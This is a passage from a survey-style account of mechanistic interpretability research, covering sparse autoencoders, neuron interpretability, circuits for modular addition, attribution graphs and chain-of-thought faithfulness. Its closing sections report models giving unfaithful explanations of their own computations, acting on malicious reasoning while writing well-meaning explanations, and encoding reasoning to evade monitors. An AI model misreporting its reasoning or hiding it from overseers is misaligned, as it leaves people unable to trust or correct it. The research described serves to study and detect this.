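If the features are the network's own, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 by training autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, with different random starting weights. Only about 30 percent of the features in a large dictionary appeared in both. Each autoencoder may have found a different part of a very large set of real features. In that case, a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the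 network lacks it.

*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how enthusiasm faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and reported different results. Features were also less specific than their names suggested. For example, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

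A more awkward result came from training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had randomised image classifiers to test saliency maps. Although the random models had learned nothing, they scored about as well as trained ones on the usual overall measures, including how well people or programs could interpret the features. One possible reason is that text already contains many overlapping features, and a random network largely preserves them. An autoencoder could then find a neat feature for Korean text because Korean differs from English, whether or not the network had learned to use the difference. The same experiments did find some features in trained models that clearly came from learning, so the result casts doubt on the scores more than on every feature.

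Autoencoders also fail to capture part of a network's activations. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's approximation, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing part therefore affects the model's predictions, and nobody can explain it from the features' names. Claflin adds in *Feature Integration Spaces* that autoencoders leave some polysemanticity even when their approximations are close.

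A dictionary of features can also omit the relations between them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* gives the example of networks that represent the days of the week in a plane, where the same rotation turns each day into the next. A dictionary with a separate entry for each day has no entry for the rotation, although the network may use it to compute which day follows Thursday.

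Results on practical tasks were disappointing too. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Because a probe needs labelled examples, it is less help to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, and an autoencoder may still find a feature that nobody thought to label.

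### A V shape

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped create the view he was arguing against. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata returned to the pictures that activate neuron 4e:55 and, after a few seconds' thought, decided that they shared a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both narrow to a point. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The flames are good evidence for the V shape, because a neuron that detected only cats and cars would not be expected to respond to them. The cat legs in the 2020 description fit the V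 shape less obviously.

The payment network has a small version of this problem. Its first hidden unit is better described as counting documents than as responding to two different things, an order alone and an invoice alone, because the count also predicts the unit's value when both are present. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that people may not recognise a network's concepts. A researcher who has never studied thermodynamics could look at a neuron that tracks entropy and see only a jumble.

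Someone who looks hard enough can find a common property in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and suggests that their common property is that Italy produces them. This could be what the neuron really stands for, or a clever guess made after seeing the list. To find out, a researcher would have to test the neuron on Italian products that weren't on the list, and on similar products from elsewhere.

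Cammarata attributes most odd mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first learns one pattern and then, as training continues, learns others that build on it. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It went on to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but each step was small. Under superposition, by contrast, things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so the other things a neuron responds to give no clue to its meaning.

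Cammarata also disputes the original evidence for superposition. The 2020 paper described a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. He and Olah never found another such circuit, and he knows of no other published example.

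Cammarata's strongest evidence from images comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to researchers. He trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers later introduced to help deep networks learn. He now finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with a single car neuron replacing several neurons for particular kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis suggests that each neuron in a smaller network should instead mix more unrelated things.

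Even if he is right about neurons, overlap may still occur elsewhere in a language model. Each layer adds its results to a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole network. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons of the kind he studies, but its residual stream has only 1,600 numbers. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to that stream. A space with 1,600 dimensions can hold at most 1,600 directions at right angles to each other, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap, however clear each neuron's meaning is.

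### Counting neurons and poles

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged about 1.7 percent of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

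A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In models like Qwen, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, the gate and the up value, and its activation is

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When the gate is strongly negative, the activation is close to zero. When the gate is strongly positive, the activation can be large, with the same sign as the up value. For example, a neuron with a gate of 4 has an activation of about 12 if the up value is 3, and about −12 if it is −3. Different texts may produce the positive and negative extremes, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. GPT-2 XL's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so its neurons have in effect only one pole.

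| Model and year | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons that passed the most generous test of an automatic explanation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | About 90% |

The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent therefore combines several changes, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz warns on his blog thezvi that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Qwen3-32B is a different and much larger model. Counting poles separately also makes neurons look cleaner. If one pole of a neuron responds to Colorado and the other to tax law, the neuron has two unrelated meanings, but each pole has only one. If 90 percent of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81 percent of neurons are clean at both poles, and many of those will have two unrelated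 meanings.

The two GPT-2 XL figures avoid these problems, but they come from different tests. The 2023 project had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron. A model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token, and the score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. A neuron could easily have one main meaning and still fail this test, if GPT-4 explained it poorly or if its weaker activations followed some other pattern. The sample of 500 is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, and most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as one meaning.

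In a note on the Qwen figure, Cammarata admits that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one considers "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these are part of its meaning is a matter of judgement. He says he included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and that the more important question is why things share a neuron.

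### The objections, and a paper with better tests

Some people at OpenAI called the essay historic. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* later reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about acquiring or partnering with it, so the company praising the essay was not neutral.

Other researchers were less enthusiastic. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of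 the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models.

Hilton's figure of 0.01 percent and Cammarata's of 90 percent can both be roughly right. A person who knows 90 percent of the words in a foreign legal code may still be unable to say what the law requires. Neither figure is precise, though, because there is no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model people understand.

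HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that neuron 4e:55, the best-known example, still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a partial concession, because it is a weaker claim than that the neuron simply detects V shapes. Nanda's objection can still apply, because even if the neuron has a good reason to detect both cats and cars, a user still can't tell from it which of them is in the picture.

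The technical paper that the essay had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November and replied more fully to the charge of loose definitions. Cammarata is one of its authors. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" by their function in the network. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, represents Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

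They also tested how much of the network this description covers. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 percent. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations to zero for each input, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent, though the error on a few rare inputs could have risen much more.

Tests of the written descriptions gave mixed results. A language model that read a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom mentions Colorado, and a description that said "western American states" might pass it too. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent as much of the damage from deleting the neuron as the best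 possible replacement would have. Descriptions also helped researchers write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were merely invented afterwards.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied four days later that everything depends on which texts the researchers used. People want explanations most when a model does something unexpected, so the descriptions should also hold for nonsense, for patterns that appear only in the prompt, and for prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The post offers no evidence that they would fail there, but success on ordinary text doesn't rule it out.

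Support came from outside Goodfire later that month. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems polysemantic if one looks only at the texts that activate it, and an automatic description based only on those texts doesn't mention the name.

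Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. Because this is a share of cases, not neurons, more than 1 percent of neurons could have a second role that seldom comes up. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were harder to trace to particular neurons. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

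*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on the kind of task where sparse autoencoders had disappointed. It reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with autoencoders. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Unlike autoencoder features, neurons need no second network and are known to be part of the model.

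Nanda also worries that even correct labels for individual neurons could miss what the neurons do together. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might, when active together, form part of a plan to take over the world, which neither label would reveal. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups, so researchers who want to rule out such combinations have to find out how neurons work together as steps in a computation.

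## Reconstructing the steps inside a network

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable step of its computation. The whole payment network is a single circuit. In a language model, a circuit might consist of a few dozen neurons, or of features extracted with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. Sawant and Krejčí describe the search for circuits as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it on the network. If the test fails, they revise the hypothesis or the division and try again.

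### Testing an account by intervention

Researchers test an account of a network's steps mainly by intervention, changing a value inside the network while it runs and checking whether the output changes as it should if the account is correct.

For a payment with an invoice but no order, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0, and the output of 1 sends the payment to review. A researcher who believes that h₂ signals that both documents are on file can test this by setting h₂ to 1, its value for a payment with both. The researcher would predict that the payment now passes, although its documents haven't changed. The output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the payment does pass. Someone who thought that h₂ detected forged invoices would have predicted that it would still go to review.

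Examples can show when a unit is active, but only an intervention shows whether the network uses it. However, setting h₂ to 1 when h₁ is already 1 puts the network in a state that no real payment produces. Copying the value of h₂ from a real payment doesn't help, because no real payment has both values at 1. A large network may react to such a state in ways that reveal little about its normal operation.

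### Addition modulo 113

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains almost completely how a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) adds numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also got nearly all the other pairs right, so it must have learned a method.

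The method places the numbers on circles. It uses five circles, one for each of k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle, the step from one number to the next is an angle of w = 2πk/113. The network then works in three steps:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Its attention and hidden neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
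3. For each candidate answer c from 0 to 112, its output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), and add up the results for the five circles.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 20 and the candidate 7, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns on every circle, so all five cosines are 1. If the five circles count equally, 7 scores 5. For the candidate 8, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2.

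One circle would not separate the candidates reliably. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. Across all five circles, 15 scores a total of 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variation in all of the network's scores, about 1.4 million numbers, and these approximate scores gave a smaller error than the real ones. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely followed a formula based on a single circle. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula raised the error by only 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged.

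The strongest evidence comes from removing parts of the hidden activations. According to the account, the output depends on only ten directions in these activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle. The error fell by half when the researchers kept only these directions, and the network did worse than guessing when they removed only these.

The account also explained the sudden improvement on new pairs. The circuit had been forming gradually since about the 1,400th pass, long before the network's answers to new pairs improved.

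This took a lot of manual work on a very small network, and it helped that the researchers recognised the trigonometry. When researchers use the wrong mathematics, a network's method can look much less interpretable than it is. Networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that they turn multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms.

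For example, the first six powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Here 6 is the third power and 4 is the fourth, so multiplying them means adding 3 and 4, which gives the seventh power. The powers repeat after six, so the seventh equals the first, which is 3. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The neurons fell into clear groups once the researchers arranged the numbers by their logarithms, which shows that a network's steps can look like noise just because nobody has tried the right description.

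### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They use the name "clock" for the method described above, because it adds angles as a clock hand does. This method requires the network to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. When they kept the attention constant, the network learned a different method, which they call the "pizza".

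The pizza method averages the two points on the circle. On a clock face, all pairs of hours with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the pizza's scores includes this weakness:

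score for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is 0 for numbers opposite each other on the circle, so every candidate gets the same score. The network reduces this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. It got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. On single circles, the pizza formula explained over 99 percent of the variation in this network's scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula.

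This matters beyond addition because researchers hope to reuse what they learn from one network on the next. That hope depends on what Sawant and Krejčí call the universality hypothesis, that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If it were false, researchers would have to investigate every network anew.

Other researchers dispute that the clock and the pizza are evidence against the hypothesis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of a single, more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several numbers. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of circuits, studying as a group all the neurons that carry a representation.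 They concluded that both types of network represent the sums in equivalent shapes and use the same algorithm.

The dispute is partly about how much detail counts as part of a method. An abstract description may be enough to show that two networks are related, but an engineer who wants to know which sums a network is likely to get wrong needs the detail about opposite numbers.

### Tracing one answer of a language model

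Nobody can examine every neuron of a large language model by hand, and its tasks rarely have a known formula. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps behind a single token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram in which features are the nodes and their effects on each other are the arrows. The method has four stages:

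1. **Replacement model.** The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's layers of neurons. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder computes a layer's output from its input, so its features can take the place of the neurons in the computation. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
2. **Graph.** For one prompt, the researchers fix the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. They add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the original, so that both give exactly the same output. The strength of each arrow is the activation of the first feature times the weight that connects it to the second.
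3. **Pruning.** A graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, which typically cuts their number to a tenth and the amount of behaviour explained by 20 percent. People then name the remaining features and group similar ones.
4. **Intervention.** The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by changing features in the original model and observing the effects.

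For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku correctly answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which works alongside the two-step route.

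### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Haiku computes 36 + 59, the graph shows two main parallel paths. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths favour 95.

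The feature for the pair works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs this intermediate step because a single feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect sums of 5 directly. The same kind of limit stops a single unit from computing "exclusive or".

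To test the graph, the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, giving them the negative of their original values. Haiku then answered 98, which kept the approximate size of the sum and ended in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The firmer result is that changing either the last-digit path or the approximate path left the other mostly intact.

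The same features are also active in texts that don't ask for a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature for 6 and 9 is active. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. This is the effect expected from the account based on one sum, although the text is very different.

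Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for this conversation contained the same two paths and no carrying. The researchers explain that the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights to produce right answers. Nothing in training forced the two to match. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carrying step, but the interventions show that the answer depends heavily on steps the model's explanation leaves out.

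### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement model without error nodes in place of a smaller test model. On prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, it chose the same next token as the test model half of the time.

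The largest gap is in explaining attention. Haiku correctly answered B, 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that a feature for the correct option led to "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step went through the attention pattern, which the method fixes in advance. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers began to address this gap by dividing the attention between two tokens into contributions from pairs of features.

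When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the graph's nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why Haiku refused. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even when an explanation depends on them. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher has to explain why the features for being unable to answer were inactive.

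The interventions are rough tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where the change had the greatest effect, so the tests confirm the direction of an effect better than its size. One layer after a change, the replacement and the original respond similarly, but the differences grow with each further layer.

Anthropic released open-source tools for applying the method to smaller public models. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Ameisen and colleagues note that neurons could be the nodes of a graph, although transcoder features scored better on all their measures. If neurons are as easy to interpret as recent work suggests, a graph of neurons would avoid the risk that the replacement model works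 differently from the original model.

Longer outputs are still hard to explain because each graph covers only one token. Lindsey and colleagues say that understanding a graph usually takes one to two hours when the method works. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours. Newer methods trace influence back through a model's written reasoning to the prompt, but they show only which words mattered, not the steps between them.

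A few steps do affect many tokens at once. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, Haiku often activated features for words that could end that line, such as "rabbit". In 25 poems, the researchers activated features for a different word, and the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that understanding of internal mechanisms still lags behind what models can do, and that models reason in ways nobody can yet trace.

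### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even if the graphs were complete and every intervention worked, more than one explanation might pass every test. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined this possibility in networks trained on logical functions such as "exclusive or", using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

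The two payment networks show how this can happen if someone joins them into one:

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄

where h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The output is 2 for a payment with exactly one document and 0 otherwise, and the department reviews anything above one half. Deleting h₃ and h₄ leaves every decision unchanged, so one researcher reports that the network counts the documents. Deleting h₁ and h₂ also leaves every decision unchanged, so another reports that it compares them. Each has found a circuit that is sufficient by itself, and each could wrongly conclude that the other's circuit does nothing.

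Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict and control a model. That is reasonable when the explanations make the same predictions, but these two circuits make different predictions for a payment with two blurred scans, as the separate networks did. An explanation meant to cover new inputs must therefore pass tests on more than the original cases.

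Addition in language models may be a real example. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent a number by its size and its remainders, and concluded that the models use something like the clock. Ameisen and colleagues, who discuss this work, see their own features as rougher and finer versions of the same method, but say that nothing guarantees theirs is the simplest way to divide up the computation. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a third account, by Feucht and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B adds plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours with the same 28 neurons in one layer. These accounts may fit together, since they concern partly different models and describe them at different levels, but nobody has shown how.

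### Mappings that fit anything

A researcher who claims that a network follows an algorithm has to specify which activations correspond to which quantities in the algorithm. In a network that adds a and b modulo 113, for example, one weighted sum of the hidden activations corresponds to cos(w(a + b)). If the mapping from activations to quantities is complicated enough, it can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

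Suppose a network has random weights and can't recognise suspicious payments, but produces a different pattern of activations for each payment. A mapping could identify each payment from its pattern and then compute whether exactly one document is on file. The researcher could then claim that the network represents "exactly one document", although only the mapping does.

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also demonstrated this on language models with random weights, using the task of completing sentences such as "After Anna and Paul had lunch, Paul handed the bill to", where the answer is Anna. The random models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough mapping, the results of the intervention tests matched an algorithm for it 100 percent of the time.

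Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only simple mappings, usually weighted sums. But this assumes that networks store information in that form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The account of addition modulo 113 is better supported than most, because Nanda and colleagues took the directions for the cosines and sines from the network's output weights. The network uses those weights to compute its output from the activations, so the researchers didn't invent the mapping.

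### What a partial account leaves open

An account of a network can be right about everything it covers and still miss what matters most. Suppose somebody adds a hidden unit to the payment network. The unit is active only for supplier number 4417, and it clears all of that supplier's payments. A researcher who studies only other suppliers will find that h₁ and h₂ explain every decision and that every intervention has the predicted effect. The researcher's account is correct for those suppliers, but it is not evidence that the network treats all suppliers alike.

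Nanda and colleagues could not fit 79 of their 512 neurons well to a single circle. Even so, an exception is unlikely to go unnoticed, because anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs and check the answers. A language model has too many possible prompts for such a check. Lindsey and colleagues accept that their method would probably miss important computations, so failing to find a dangerous mechanism with it is only weak evidence that the model has none.

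### Measuring an explanation by a proof

Jason Gross and colleagues proposed in 2024 using an explanation of a model to prove how well it performs. A proof has to cover every input, so it can't leave out part of the network. Researchers can prove a small model's accuracy without understanding it by running it on every input, but this takes a huge amount of computation. If they understand the mechanism, they should be able to prove nearly the same result with much less computation.

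Suppose the accounts department uses a network with 30 yes-or-no inputs that flags a payment when exactly one document is on file:

y = ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2)

where s is the sum of the inputs. Checking every input takes more than a billion runs. Someone who notices that the output depends only on the number of documents needs to check just 31 cases, from 0 to 30. That one insight shortens the proof about 35 million times, which is a fair measure of how much it explains.

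Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 types of proof and compared each proof's length with how close its guaranteed accuracy came to the model's actual accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave guarantees closer to the actual accuracy. The approach also discourages mappings that could fit anything, since a complicated mapping makes the proof longer.

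The main obstacle is noise. The weights of a trained network never match a neat formula exactly, and a proof has to cover the case where all the deviations push in the worst direction. A thousand random errors of 0.001 would typically add up to about 0.03, but if nothing more is known about them, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. These allowances grow from layer to layer until the proof guarantees almost nothing.

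Later in 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, including Gross, applied the same approach to the pizza method. They found that the hidden neurons together approximate the area under a curve, each contributing one rectangle. The earlier account had described what these neurons compute but had not fully explained how. But these proofs cover very small networks, and nobody has a comparable proof for a commercial language model.

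### Training with few weights

Another response is to train networks whose circuits are easier to find. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

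The researchers found the circuit for a task by removing as many parts of the model as they could while it still performed well. They replaced each removed part's activation with its average. One task was to close a quoted piece of text in Python code with the type of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. This is almost as easy to follow as a chain of MYCIN's rules, though people still had to name the steps.

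A second circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging the opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, and they could make the model close too few brackets by lengthening the list. Correctly predicting a new mistake is a harder test of an explanation than accounting for answers people have already seen.

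Gao and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary models with similar error on their training text, and found that the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. But a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao estimated that the models were at most as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

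These circuits also explain the sparse models, not the ones people use. The team has early results from linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a readable feature in the first produces a corresponding change in the second. But the sparse model is then another replacement model and, as with attribution graphs, researchers have to check that the ordinary model works the same way.

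## Models that explain themselves in words

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer instead of tracing its circuits. It replies in fluent sentences, much as MYCIN did when a doctor typed WHY. But MYCIN's explanation facility looked up the rules that had produced the decision, so it couldn't cite a rule that the program had not used. A language model has no such record. The same network that produced the answer generates the explanation, one token at a time, like everything else it writes.

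Training does little to make these explanations faithful. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, its explanation included carrying the 1, which it had not done. Such an account is more like a reconstructive explanation, or the reasons shoppers gave for choosing among identical stockings, than a trace of the computation.

### Before the answer or after it

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought because this improves their answers to hard questions.

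A model can also explain an answer it has already given. The explanation comes too late to affect the answer, but it may still be accurate, since attention gives the model access to activations from earlier tokens. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested models with extreme hints, some expressing hatred towards humans, and found that models could act on malicious reasoning and still produce explanations that looked well-intentioned.

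### Tasks that need written reasoning

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before it produces a token. Suppose a coin lies under the leftmost of three cups, and the prompt lists 500 swaps of two cups. An 80-layer model can't follow the swaps one at a time without writing anything down. If it writes down the coin's position after each swap, it needs only the previous position and the next swap to work out each new one.

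The model then computes its answer through the written reasoning, and a researcher can check this by editing that reasoning. Changing line 300 from "left" to "middle" should change the later positions and the final answer in a predictable way. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that when a task required written reasoning, models struggled to hide that reasoning from a monitor unless they had substantial help.

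Even then, the text may not mean what it seems to. A model could write "red" for left and "blue" for right. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in a chain of thought in ways human readers can't interpret. The model might also write less than expected because it found a shortcut, such as combining the swaps in groups.

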